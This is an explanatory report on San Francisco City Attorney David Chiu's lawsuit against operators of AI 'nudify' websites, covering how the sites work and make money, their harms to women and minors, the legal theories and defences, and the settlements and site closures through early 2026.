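# San Francisco's lawsuit against AI "nudify" websites

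## What are nudify websites, and why did San Francisco sue them?

A nudify website uses artificial intelligence (AI) to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. The user uploads a picture, perhaps one from a yearbook or a social media account, and the site returns an image with the same face on an invented naked body. A sexual or nude image of an identifiable person, whether real or AI-made like these, is called a nonconsensual intimate image (NCII) if someone creates or shares it without that person's consent.

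In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 heavily visited nudify websites in San Francisco Superior Court. Chiu's team believed the case, *People v. Sol Ecom*, was the first government lawsuit of its kind. Victims had gone to court before, usually to get pictures removed or to hold the person who made them accountable. Jennifer King of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence said in KQED's *San Francisco Takes on Makers of AI-Generated 'Deepfake' Pornography in Landmark Lawsuit* (2024) that this case was new because it targeted the companies that make the images possible. The city's descriptions of those companies are allegations, except where a court has ruled on them or an operator has admitted them.

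### From image model to paid website

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces AI-made fake nudes to December 2017, when Reddit users used a face-swap model to make nude pictures of women celebrities. The early models required technical skill and gave uneven results. An app called DeepNude let people without that skill make the images, and it drew more than 95,000 active users. A 2019 study found that the app could not generate images of men because its training pictures showed only women.

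The larger change came when companies began to publish general-purpose image models. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* describes the process. A developer trains a model on hundreds of millions of pictures and their accompanying text so that it can draw or edit an image from a written description. Some developers release their models as "open source", which lets anyone download them and train them further on pictures they choose. This extra training, called fine-tuning, makes a model better at producing a particular kind of image, and people have fine-tuned these models on pornography. In its press release, *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), the city added that some had also trained them on child sexual abuse material. The adapted models can identify the clothing and body in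 a photograph and replace them with a photorealistic nude body while keeping the face.

Developers can build safeguards into their next release, but they cannot recall earlier releases or the models fine-tuned from them, which stay in circulation. A court can act against businesses that make such images easy to produce, but King said that even a complete win in the suit would probably not stop private users from making them on their own machines.

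The city did not tie any of the 16 sites to a particular model. Karun Tilak, the deputy city attorney who signed the complaint, said at the press conference that it was not entirely clear which software the sites used. According to GovTech's *San Francisco Sues Websites Over Non-Consensual AI Nudes*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report, Tilak thought older versions of programs such as Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, could probably produce the images. This is at least plausible, since Ding and colleagues describe tens of thousands of variants of Stable Diffusion and a similar model, Flux, that people have fine-tuned to produce NCII, mostly of women.

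### How the sites make money

Most of the operators gave away a few nude images and then charged for more. On some sites, Defirex, an Estonian company, and Itai Tech, a British one, instead offered a free picture of the woman in a bikini or lingerie and charged for the nude. Itai OÜ, another Estonian company, produced the nude immediately but blurred it until the user paid. Customers bought credits, with names such as "coins", "gems" and "tokens", individually or through a subscription. One unidentified operator also sold "VIP coins" that unlocked a menu of sexual poses for the person in the photograph.

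The San Francisco City Attorney made these allegations about each operator, with the payment methods pleaded "on information and belief", meaning that the city believed them to be true without yet having proof:

| Operator in the original complaint | Sites | Visits, January to June 2024 | Payment | Sites producing nudes of minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol Ecom | 1 | over 12 million | Apple Pay, PayPal, Venmo, Cash App, cryptocurrency | none alleged |
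| Briver | 2 | about 5.5 million | credit card, PayPal, cryptocurrency | 2 |
| Itai Tech | 4 | about 56.6 million | PayPal, cryptocurrency | 1 |
| Defirex | 1 | 18.8 million | card, PayPal, cryptocurrency | none alleged |
| Itai OÜ | 1 | over 6.1 million | card, PayPal, Apple Pay, Google Pay, cryptocurrency | none alleged |
| Augustin Gribinets | 1 | over 5.8 million | card, Cash App, Link, cryptocurrency | 1 |
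| Doe #1 | 1 | over 32 million | cryptocurrency | 1 |
| Doe #2 | 2 | over 22.5 million, plus 166,000 in three months on a newer site | bank card, cryptocurrency | 2 |
| Doe #3 | 1 | almost 13.5 million | cryptocurrency | 1 |
| Doe #4 | 1 | over 20 million | cryptocurrency | 1 |
| Doe #5 | 1 | about 26.9 million | PayPal, Apple Pay, Cash App, Venmo, Wise, AliPay, cryptocurrency | none alleged |

Every operator took cryptocurrency, and three of the five unidentified ones apparently took nothing else. The rest also accepted ordinary payment brands. Ten of the eleven operators let users sign in with a Google account, and some also accepted Discord, Apple, X or Telegram accounts. The pattern extends well beyond the defendants. In 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reviewed 85 nudify websites for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. It found that 53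 offered Google sign-in and 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery.

Some services also pay affiliates to find customers. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, describes schemes in which affiliates post referral links and earn a share of the revenue those links bring in. One prominent service claimed $2.6 million in affiliate profits, a figure Graphika could not verify. By mid-2025, a growing number of services could also turn a single photograph into a short explicit video, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*.

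Seven of the eleven operators in the San Francisco suit told users that they needed permission from the person pictured, but the city alleges that none of the eleven checked. Their advertising implied that users didn't need consent, with promises such as "see anybody nude" and "nudify anyone". The site that Gribinets allegedly ran told men not to waste time "taking her out on dates" when they could use the site "to get her nudes". The city used slogans like these to argue that the operators knew their sites' main purpose.

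The city alleged that nine of the 16 sites would also create fake nudes from photographs of girls under 18, because their operators had not used available technology for detecting images of minors. It accused the other seven only of creating fake nudes of adults, and did not describe what screening they had, if any.

Operators could also easily move their services to new websites. In May 2024, Doe #2 moved the "Undress" feature from one site to a new one and assured customers that the functions and prices would stay the same.

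### How many people use them

The city reported that the 16 sites received more than 200 million visits in the first six months of 2024. The figures for the individual sites add up to roughly 220 million, ranging from 133,924 visits for the least visited to over 32 million for the most visited. The top five sites received well over half of the total. Visit counts don't directly measure how many people used the sites or how many pictures they made, and the city gave no separate figure for California.

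Later counts cover more of the market. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, identified 181 nudify websites with a combined total of over 40 million unique visitors a month, including 9 million to the most popular site. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reported just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, up 4% in six months. These figures are hard to reconcile, since ISD's count of unique visitors to one site is almost as high as Indicator's count of visits to ten. The two organisations used different lists of sites, and estimates of web traffic are rough. It seems safe to say that nudify sites receive tens of millions of visits a month, but it is hard to be more exact.

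### What the images do to people

The city's main example came from a middle school in Beverly Hills, where fake nudes of 16 eighth-grade girls circulated among students in February 2024. The school district expelled five eighth-graders for making and sharing them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit*. The city cited the images, along with incidents at other schools in California, Washington and New Jersey, as evidence of what such tools do, but it did not allege that any of the 16 sites had produced the Beverly Hills images.

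The city also pointed to extortion. In June 2023, the FBI's *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content* warned that, as of April, more victims were reporting blackmail with fake sexual images made from their social media posts or video chats. The blackmailers typically wanted money, gift cards, or real sexual images of the victim. Many victims didn't know the fakes existed until someone else told them.

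A victim who does find out has few options. The images carry no mark that links them to a website, Yvonne Meré, Chiu's chief deputy, told reporters, so the victim usually cannot tell which service made them. This largely explains why a public prosecutor had to bring the case, because a private plaintiff would first have to work out whom to sue. The FBI also says that once other people have posted an image, removing it is extremely difficult if not impossible.

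Punishing the classmates who make the pictures does not remove the tool they used. *Boys are taking images of female classmates and using AI to deepfake*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien and Hadero, 2024), describes a case in Almendralejo, a town in southern Spain. A juvenile court there sentenced 15 schoolmates of the victims to a year of probation, but the app they had used was still easy to find online. The European Commission had already written that the app "does not appear" to fall under the EU's new online safety rules, because it was not a big enough platform.

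UNICEF estimated in *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, the rate was one child in 25. Researchers ran nationally representative household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, then scaled up the national rates using population data and estimates of how many children go online.

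The American figure is similar. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed about 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. One in 17 said they had been targets, and one in eight said they knew someone who had been, Thorn's research chief Melissa Stroebel told PBS in *How AI is being used to create explicit deepfake images*. Both surveys depend on what young people know and are willing to disclose, and neither separates deepfakes made with nudify websites from those made in other ways. The true rates may well be higher, since many victims do not know that the images exist.

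Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 8% had created AI-generated sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). That includes content depicting wholly fictional people, so the share who have made NCII must be smaller, but the survey does not report it.

### How the city came to sue

The case began when Meré, who has a teenage daughter, read a New York Times article about boys who used nudify apps on their female classmates. Meré texted it to Sara Eisenberg, who runs the unit of the office that looks for social problems it can tackle through litigation, and the two took it to Chiu, according to The New York Times' *San Francisco Moves to Lead Fight Against Deepfake Nudes*. Chiu approved an investigation. He recalled being "incredibly surprised" to learn that nobody had gone after these websites before,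 in an interview with Mantzarlis (2026) for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*.

A city attorney is the city government's lawyer. The office advises the mayor, the Board of Supervisors and more than 100 departments and other public bodies, and represents San Francisco in court. Chiu, a former criminal prosecutor and state legislator, took the post in November 2021 after the mayor appointed him. He won an election to keep it in November 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *David Chiu (California)*. State law allows the office to sue on behalf of the People of the State of California, as it did in this case.

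Chiu's lawyers filed the complaint on the night of Wednesday 14 August 2024 and announced it the next day. They named five companies and one individual, Gribinets, a resident of Estonia. They also sued 50 Doe defendants, placeholders for people they had not yet identified. Five of those placeholders stood for the operators of six sites that together accounted for slightly more than half of all the visits the city had counted. Chiu told O'Brien and Hadero that the office would use its subpoena power to find out who ran the sites, and it later identified several of the hidden owners.

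The city asked the court to shut the sites down, bar the defendants from running similar sites, and impose a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation. It also wanted the order to bind companies the sites depended on, including domain registrars, web hosts, payment processors and login providers, though it had not sued any of them.

The city blacked out the sites' addresses in the public copy of the complaint available in August 2024 to avoid sending them more visitors. The Associated Press left the sites' names out of its report for the same reason. The San Francisco City Attorney's later *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) prints the addresses in full.

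## What laws does the suit rely on, and how strong is the theory?

When the city filed its case, California law already let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Public lawyers could not enforce that law directly until lawmakers passed AB 621 in 2025, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. Some of the other laws that seemed to fit were federal criminal laws, which only federal prosecutors can enforce. The city used a statute about business competition to bring all of these laws into one civil case.

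### How the Unfair Competition Law works

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, bans any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". The city relies mainly on the ban on "unlawful" practices. A business practice that breaks another law also violates the UCL, so the city can seek the UCL's remedies for it. Lawyers call this "borrowing" the other law. Because the case is civil, the city faces a lower standard of proof than a criminal prosecutor would, even where the borrowed law is a criminal one.

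Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* allows the state attorney general, district attorneys and "a city attorney in a city and county", among others, to bring such a case. San Francisco is both a city and a county, so its city attorney qualifies. The city does not have to show that it lost money or property, but a private person does. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her may suffer badly without losing either, so the UCL would often not help her.

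A district attorney can obtain an injunction and penalties covering the whole state if some of the violations happened in that attorney's county, according to the law firm Severson. San Francisco's city attorney gets the power to sue from the same section of the law, so the same rule probably applies.

The city asked for $2,500 per violation, the most a judge can award under Section 17206, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. It did not say what counts as one violation. If each fake nude counts, a site that made 1,000 of them could owe up to $2.5 million. In a settlement announced by the San Francisco City Attorney (2025), Briver agreed to pay $100,000, an amount equal to the maximum penalty for only 40 violations.

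### The claim against every operator

The city accuses all the defendants of breaking four laws, or of aiding and abetting others who broke them (knowingly helping or encouraging them to do it). The San Francisco City Attorney kept the same four in the second amended complaint of March 2025:

- California Civil Code section 1708.86(b)(1), on creating and intentionally disclosing sexually explicit images of a person without consent.
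- California Civil Code section 1708.85(a), on intentionally distributing images of a person's intimate body parts without consent.
- California Penal Code section 647(j)(4), which makes it a crime to distribute such images of an identifiable person.
- 15 U.S.C. section 6851(b)(1), a federal civil law on knowingly or recklessly disclosing intimate images in interstate commerce.

None of the four fits a nudify website perfectly. The Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, notes that privacy law has often left out deepfake pornography because it is synthetic. A fake nude puts a real woman's face on a body that isn't hers, so an operator can argue that the picture shows no intimate part of her.

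Section 1708.86 covers deepfakes, but its older wording may not cover still pictures, which are mostly what the sites in this case sold. That wording defined sexually explicit material as any portion of "an audiovisual work" showing the person nude or in sexual conduct, according to a California State Senate analysis. A defendant could argue that a still picture is not an audiovisual work. AB 621 changed the phrase to "a visual or audiovisual work", according to a California State Assembly analysis. That helps with later conduct, but a defendant could cite the change as a sign that the old wording did not cover still pictures.

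### One upload, step by step

The bigger difficulty is that all four laws are about sharing. Suppose a man uploads an ordinary photograph of an adult colleague, who knows nothing about it, and the site returns a fake nude only to him.

Before AB 621, section 1708.86(b)(1) applied to a person who "creates and intentionally discloses" the material, so creating the image was not enough to violate it. The other three laws apply only to distribution or disclosure. Unless sending the image back to the user counts as sharing it, the site has not directly broken any of the four.

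The city argues that delivering an image to the user who requested it counts as distribution. It alleges that each operator creates the images and distributes them "to users". This argument is decent because the image moves from the company's server to a customer, who has often paid for it. The federal statute also defines "disclose" broadly, to include transferring an image or making it accessible. There would be no transfer if the user had generated the image with a model on his own laptop.

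An operator would answer that it delivered a picture to the man who ordered it, as a photo lab does with prints, and that these laws exist to stop *other* people from seeing it. The city's own wording gives this argument some support. It alleges that the operators know the images will cause severe emotional distress "if disclosed", which suggests that disclosure happens later.

If the man posts the picture in an office group chat, he has plainly disclosed it, and the city can argue that the site aided and abetted him. For the criminal laws, the city relies on California Penal Code section 31 and 18 U.S.C. section 2(a), which treat a person who helps with a crime as having committed it. The city cites no similar provision for the civil laws. The omission matters most for section 6851, because federal courts do not usually read aiding-and-abetting liability into a civil statute that doesn't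 mention it.

The city would also have to show what the operator knew. The operator doesn't know who this man is or what he plans to do, so the city points to what the operators told customers in general. Someone who advertises a website as a way "to get her nudes" can't easily claim surprise when a customer misuses it. Still, knowing that many customers will share their pictures isn't quite the same as knowing that this one will. And if he never shares the picture, he has broken none of these four laws, so the operator can't have aided a violation. The city did not identify any particular user who had shared an image from one of the sites.

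### Images of minors

The city brought a separate claim against the operators whose sites allegedly accepted pictures of girls under 18. This claim relies on 13 further provisions, four from California law and nine from federal law. Some of them forbid making or possessing an image, whether or not anyone shares it.

| What the law forbids | California Penal Code | Federal law (18 U.S.C.) |
|---|---|---|
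| Making obscene images | 311.3(a), of minors | 1465 and 1466, of anyone; 1466A(a)(1), of minors; all three require an intent to distribute |
| Distributing obscene images | 311.2(a), of anyone; 311.2(b), of minors, for commercial gain | 1466, of anyone, as a business; 1466A(a)(1), of minors |
| Distributing, receiving or selling sexual images of minors | 311.2(c), to adults | 2252A(a)(1), (a)(2) and (a)(4)(B) |
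| Possessing sexual images of minors | none cited | 1466A(b)(1) and 2252A(a)(5)(B) |
| Making or distributing altered sexual images of identifiable minors | none cited | 2252A(a)(7) |

In the original complaint, the San Francisco City Attorney brought this claim against seven operators. By March 2025 the city had dropped it against Itai Tech but kept it against Briver, Gribinets and four people it had since identified: Artem and Bakhadyr Ashirbekov, Richard Tang and Gaofan Xu.

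These laws apply even to images that nobody shares, but nearly all of them require the defendant to act "knowingly". The city mainly alleges that the operators failed to use available technology to detect images of minors, which is different from knowing. The city's evidence is better against the Ashirbekovs, whose newer site allegedly invited users to "[p]ick age, body type, and more", which would mean they had at least thought about age.

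Many of these provisions also cover a nude picture of a minor only if it is obscene or shows sexual conduct. Federal law counts some displays of the genitals as sexual conduct, so many of the fakes might qualify, but the city would have to prove that they do. The city accuses one site of selling a menu of sexual poses, but that site is among those it accuses of depicting adults but not minors.

### The "unfair" branch

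The UCL bans "unfair" practices as well as unlawful ones, and the city argues as a fallback that creating nudified images is unfair in itself. This argument doesn't require that the images were shared or that another law was broken. The city says the practice offends established public policy, causes harm to consumers that greatly outweighs any benefit, and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous and/or substantially injurious to consumers".

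This balancing test is probably the city's best answer to the man who keeps the picture to himself. It weighs the harms to the women and girls depicted against whatever good the service does, perhaps for adults who want fake nudes of themselves. In February 2026, Thorn and other internet safety organisations called for a complete ban on nudify tools because "this functionality serves no good purpose", Mantzarlis reported.

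The unfairness argument is also the least predictable one in the case. California courts have used several tests of unfairness in consumer cases, and the city's three reasons combine some of them. Claiming harm to "consumers" is also awkward, because the consumer of a nudify website is the person who pays for the picture, and that person got what he wanted. The city would have to persuade a judge to count the woman in the photograph as well, or rely on public policy instead.

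### What the city asked the court to order

The city asked for an injunction that would close every website the defendants run that is "capable of" creating NCII of identifiable people. It also asked for its legal costs, but not for damages for victims, so any penalties would go to the government.

An operator could not avoid the injunction just by taking a site offline. Section 17203, the UCL's injunction provision, applies to anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). By March 2025 many of the sites seemed to have gone offline, but the city argued that their owners would probably restart them or open new ones unless a court stopped them.

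The order would require any company that the sites depend on to stop facilitating access to the sites once it received notice of the injunction.

### Section 230

Section 230, a US federal law, generally shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law does not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The Mercury News reported that Tang, an Illinois resident accused of running one of the sites, relied on both Section 230 and free speech in his defence. He later settled.

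Section 230 looks like a weak defence for a nudify website on the facts the city alleges. The law treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating content as a provider of that content, and the operator's model generated the nudity that makes the picture unlawful. An operator can describe the site as a neutral tool because the user supplied a photograph of a clothed person and asked the site to alter it, but Tang's alleged promise of "the most powerful image deepfake AI" makes the site harder to describe that way.

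Section 230 is a much stronger defence for companies less directly involved in making the images. According to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe when it was full of scam apps made by other people. The judge let the plaintiffs amend their complaint.

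Section 230's exception for federal criminal law probably doesn't cover the city's claims about images of minors. Courts have generally limited the exception to actual prosecutions, and this is a civil suit that bases its claims on violations of criminal law.

### Free speech

The First Amendment objection is more serious, at least for pictures of adults. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity or sexual images of real children. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography that involved no real child, but it did not decide whether the First Amendment protects altered pictures of real children, such as a fake nude of an identifiable classmate. A fake nude of an adult is often not obscene, so the government needs another good reason to restrict it.

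The city bases its argument on consent, since the laws it borrows target pictures of real people who never agreed to them. Section 1708.86 also has exceptions for protected speech, which the State Senate analysis lists as matters of legitimate public concern, works of political or newsworthy value, and anything else the state or federal constitution protects. A private fake nude of a colleague seems unlikely to fit any of these.

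The injunction is harder to defend than the statutes. A law against disclosing an image applies to one picture at a time, and a court can ask whether the person shown consented. An order closing every site "capable of" making NCII would also stop pictures of consenting adults and invented people. Read literally, it could even cover a general image editor if a defendant ran one. A judge could fix much of this by limiting the order to sites whose main purpose is making NCII, roughly the line AB 621 later drew.

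Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reported that legal experts thought the litigation might lead to broader First Amendment challenges. In July 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought one such challenge when it sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) called the case a good one and the law very badly drafted, although the technology policy blog is critical of Musk. San Francisco's position is easier to defend because it sued particular businesses over their alleged conduct and did not try to ban a technology.

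### Operators abroad

Of the ten defendants named in March 2025, seven were outside the United States: three in Estonia, two in Spain, one in Britain and one in China. Only Sol Ecom had a California address. A California court can rule against an out-of-state defendant only if the defendant has enough connection to the state, and running a website that people there can open usually isn't enough.

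The city said little about this. It alleged, on information and belief, that the defendants were doing business unlawfully in San Francisco, but did not say how many Californian customers they had. Some of its other allegations help a little, such as the claim that Gribinets, in Estonia, accepted Cash App, which suggests American customers, though not necessarily Californian ones. Chiu was confident that a court could hold the companies liable, according to Daily Journal's *SF City Attorney files lawsuit against deepfake nude image generators* (2024).

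Even if the city clearly wins, it might struggle to collect penalties, since courts in other countries are generally reluctant to enforce those owed to a foreign government. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2024) that Chiu had "an uphill battle" but might get some sites taken offline if their operators ignored the suit. The city could then win by default and obtain orders affecting domain-name registrars. On this view, the order to outside companies matters most in the case, because a registrar can disable a site's address wherever its owner lives.

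### Companies that are not defendants

An injunction normally binds the defendants and people who knowingly act together with them. That group does not obviously include a registrar that sold a defendant a domain name years ago.

The city can cite section 17203, which lets a court make the orders necessary to prevent unfair competition "by any person". It can also argue that its proposed order would affect only companies that had received notice, and that a company that keeps serving a site after learning of an injunction is no longer an innocent supplier. But "any person" in section 17203 means any person engaged in an unfair practice, and hosting a website is not in itself unfair. The companies would also have had no chance to present their side before the court made the order.

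San Francisco's plan to win by default and then send the order to outside companies looks quite similar to one that failed in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018). In that case, a lawyer won a default judgment against the author of defamatory reviews on Yelp, along with an order telling Yelp, which was not a party, to remove them. The California Supreme Court threw out the order to Yelp, and the lead opinion relied on Section 230. The city could argue that a registrar or payment processor does a different job from a site that publishes reviews, but a web host would have a good chance of winning on the same ground as Yelp.

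The city has avoided part of this argument because some registrars and registries agreed to help take sites down during its investigation.

### Has a judge ruled on any of this?

No court appears to have tested the city's theory in a contested hearing. The San Francisco Superior Court approved the Briver judgment on 30 May 2025, but the two sides had already agreed on its terms, so the judge did not have to decide whether the theory was right. In February 2026, Chiu told Mantzarlis that Briver and Tang had settled, that the city expected default judgments against at least three other defendants, and that it was still trying to serve Xu. Neither that account nor the city's announcement of the Briver settlement mentions a judge ruling on Section 230, free speech, jurisdiction or the order to outside companies after hearing both sides. The expected defaults are unlikely to produce such a ruling,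 because defendants who don't appear in court make no arguments for the judge to consider.

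## What happened to the websites and their operators?

By March 2025, less than seven months after the city sued, ten of the original 16 websites appeared to be offline. No judge had ruled against any operator, and the city had only recently identified some of them.

### Finding the hidden operators

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu named six operators and identified five others only as Does. People who run nudify websites often hide their identities. O'Brien and Hadero reported that when the Associated Press contacted one service in late 2023, it claimed its "CEO is based and moves throughout the USA" but offered no evidence. *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI* (Pena, 2025) reports that Chiu's office made progress partly by contacting companies whose search engines or payment methods the sites used.

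The city amended its complaint twice. In the second amended complaint, filed on 10 March 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney named ten defendants and 22 sites. It did not explain which Doe had turned out to be whom, but it quoted the same advertising slogans as before, so the two versions are easy to match:

- Doe #1 and Doe #4 were both Gaofan Xu, a resident of China who also goes by Simon Xu. Xu's two sites had over 52 million visits in six months, almost a quarter of the traffic in the whole case.
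- Doe #2 was Artem and Bakhadyr Ashirbekov, who live in Spain.
- Doe #3 was Richard Tang, who lives in Illinois.
- Doe #5 was Sol Ecom, which the city had already sued over a different site.

The Sol Ecom match is the least certain, because the city alleges only "on information and belief" that the company owns Doe #5's site, ClothOff. Both sites greeted users with "Have someone to undress?" and gave step-by-step advice on choosing pictures that would produce "good" results. This offers some support for the claim, but one operator could have copied the other's text.

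The city also attributed five new sites to Sol Ecom, four of them with ClothOff in their names. The five sites account for most of the increase from 16 sites to 22. Itai Tech's total rose from four to five.

Itai OÜ, an Estonian company with a registered address in Serbia, dropped out of the case. The city had originally sued it, but now said that another Estonian company, CodeBionic Labs, ran the same site. CodeBionic has the same registered address and contact address in Tallinn as Defirex. The two may have a common owner or may just use the same company-registration service. The city treats them as separate businesses and doesn't allege a link.

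The city's allegations against Itai Tech became weaker, and it did not say why. In August 2024, it stated outright that two of the company's four sites produced fake nudes, and that one of these also accepted photographs of girls. By March 2025, it alleged outright that one of five sites produced fake nudes, and made the same allegation about the other four only on information and belief. It no longer accused any of the five of producing images of minors, which explains why it dropped Itai Tech from that claim.

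The city also added the word "effectively" to its allegation that Briver failed to use available technology "to detect images of minors". It made this change for no other operator. Briver may have had a filter that didn't work well, although the city doesn't describe one.

### How sites closed before any judgment

In the March 2025 filing, the city said 15 of the 22 sites appeared inaccessible. These 15 included all seven sites attributed to Sol Ecom and both of Xu's. The city reported no closures at Itai Tech or Defirex. Ten of the 15 were among the original 16 sites, and those ten had received about 140 million visits in the first half of 2024, nearly two-thirds of the total.

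The city had no judgment to enforce at this stage, but "certain domain registrars and registries were willing to cooperate" in taking sites down, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). A registrar sells domain names to website owners, and a registry keeps the master list of names with a particular ending, such as ".com". Either can suspend a name so that browsers can no longer use it to find the site. Registrars' contracts usually allow them to do this when a customer uses a name for something illegal, so they don't need to wait for a court order.

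Suspending a domain name is quick, but it doesn't affect the operator's servers, image model or customer list. The operator can buy another name, connect it to the same servers and give customers the new address.

The city has not said which registrars helped or which sites they took down, and some operators may have closed their own sites when they learned of the suit. It is therefore unclear how many closures the registrars caused, or how many would have happened without the lawsuit. However, so many closures within a few months are unlikely to be a coincidence.

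### The Briver settlement

The city won its first judgment on 30 May 2025, when the San Francisco Superior Court approved a stipulated judgment (one agreed to by both sides) against Briver, a New Mexico company. Briver accepted a permanent injunction and agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties.

The penalty, equal to the maximum for 40 violations, is small for a business of this size. Briver's two sites had about 5.5 million visits in the first half of 2024, so the penalty comes to less than two cents a visit. If even one visit in a thousand had produced a picture, and each picture counted as a violation, the maximum would have been almost $14 million. The city did not explain how the parties chose the figure. It had reasons to accept a low one, since a trial would have exposed the weak points in its legal theory and Briver may not have had much money to collect.

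The injunction probably matters more to the city than the money. It bars Briver and its owners from operating any website that creates nonconsensual deepfake pornography, so they can't lawfully reopen under a new name. California law allows a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of the injunction, more than twice the maximum for an original violation. To enforce the injunction, the city would still have to find any new site and prove who ran it.

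### How many sites have really closed?

City officials have given several counts of the closures, and the counts don't quite fit together:

| When | Sites closed | How officials described them |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 11 | "no longer in existence" |
| March 2025 | 10 of the original 16, 15 of all 22 | appear "to no longer be accessible" |
| June 2025 | 10 | "offline or no longer accessible in California" |
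| February 2026 | 11 | shut down, "at least in California" |

The earliest and most sweeping count comes from Yvonne Meré, Chiu's chief deputy, in an NBC Bay Area report copied in the AI Incident Database. Meré also said that "the actors that we targeted have now gone out of that business". That was too strong, because in March the city had reported no closures at Itai Tech, the operator with the most visits in the original complaint.

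In March, only one of Briver's two sites appeared to be closed. By June, the city said both were shut down, which should have brought its total to 11 if the other closures had lasted. The June count was lower, so either another site had come back or the city had not updated its count.

The 11 closures that Chiu reported in February 2026 could be the ten from March plus Briver's other site. If so, the five original sites still open would be the four run by Itai Tech and the one run by Defirex, which together received about a third of the visits cited in the original complaint. This is only a guess, because the city has not published a list of the closed sites.

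When a registrar suspends a domain name, the name stops working everywhere. But the city's phrase "in California" could also cover sites that have only blocked visitors who seem to be in the state. Californians can often get around such a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. A user in Nevada wouldn't need a VPN and could still upload a photograph of a woman in San Francisco, so the block wouldn't protect her from users in other states.

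Even a site that is offline everywhere may come back. The city warned that operators would probably restart their sites or open new ones. This was reasonable, but the city used almost the same sentence for every operator whose sites had gone down, and its paragraph about the Ashirbekovs mistakenly named Gribinets's site. The warning seems more like standard wording to support an injunction than evidence of any operator's plans.

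### Tang's settlement

When the city announced the Briver settlement on 2 June 2025, it still listed Tang among the remaining defendants. Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit* reported that Tang was refusing to stop operating. This is hard to reconcile with the March filing, in which the city said his site appeared to be inaccessible. The site may have come back online or remained accessible outside California, or the news aggregator's short summary may have simplified what Tang said.

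Tang had settled by 11 February 2026, when Mantzarlis published an interview with Chiu. The city does not appear to have announced the exact date or terms, so it is unclear whether Tang paid anything or accepted an injunction like Briver's. His case was probably the city's best chance of a contested ruling on its legal theory, and also one of its bigger risks, because he lived in the United States and had publicly raised Section 230 and free speech, the defences a judge would most need to consider.

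### Where the other defendants stood in February 2026

Chiu told Mantzarlis that the city had served eight defendants, meaning it had formally delivered the lawsuit to them. The city expected three default judgments, against Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs. Xu was the only defendant it had yet to serve.

Chiu counted eight defendants served and one unserved, a total of nine, but the city had named ten. The totals would match if he counted the two Ashirbekovs as one defendant. In that case, the city had also served Sol Ecom, Gribinets and the Ashirbekovs, but Chiu did not say what had happened to them since.

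| Operator | Alleged location | Sites | Reported inaccessible, March 2025 | Status, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol Ecom | Los Angeles | 7 | 7 | unresolved |
| Briver | New Mexico | 2 | 1 (both by June) | settled, $100,000 and injunction |
| Itai Tech | Britain | 5 | 0 | default judgment expected |
| Defirex | Estonia | 1 | 0 | default judgment expected |
| CodeBionic Labs | Estonia | 1 | 1 | default judgment expected |
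| Augustin Gribinets | Estonia | 1 | 1 | unresolved |
| Artem and Bakhadyr Ashirbekov | Spain | 2 | 2 | unresolved |
| Richard Tang | Illinois | 1 | 1 | settled, terms not announced |
| Gaofan Xu | China | 2 | 2 | not served |

When a defendant ignores the suit, the city still has to apply for a default judgment. It first asks the court to record that the defendant missed the deadline to reply, and then submits evidence to support the penalties and orders it wants. A judge can grant less than the city asks for.

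The city can't take the first of these steps against Xu until it serves him. Under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad, papers for someone in China must normally go through a Chinese government authority, which can take a year or more. Xu's sites were among those that appeared offline in March 2025, so the city may have closed them for now without being able to stop him from opening others.

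News coverage since February 2026 does not appear to mention any further judgment in the case. The city made headlines again that July over letters to Apple and Google about 13 mobile apps, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*.

### ClothOff and the regulators abroad

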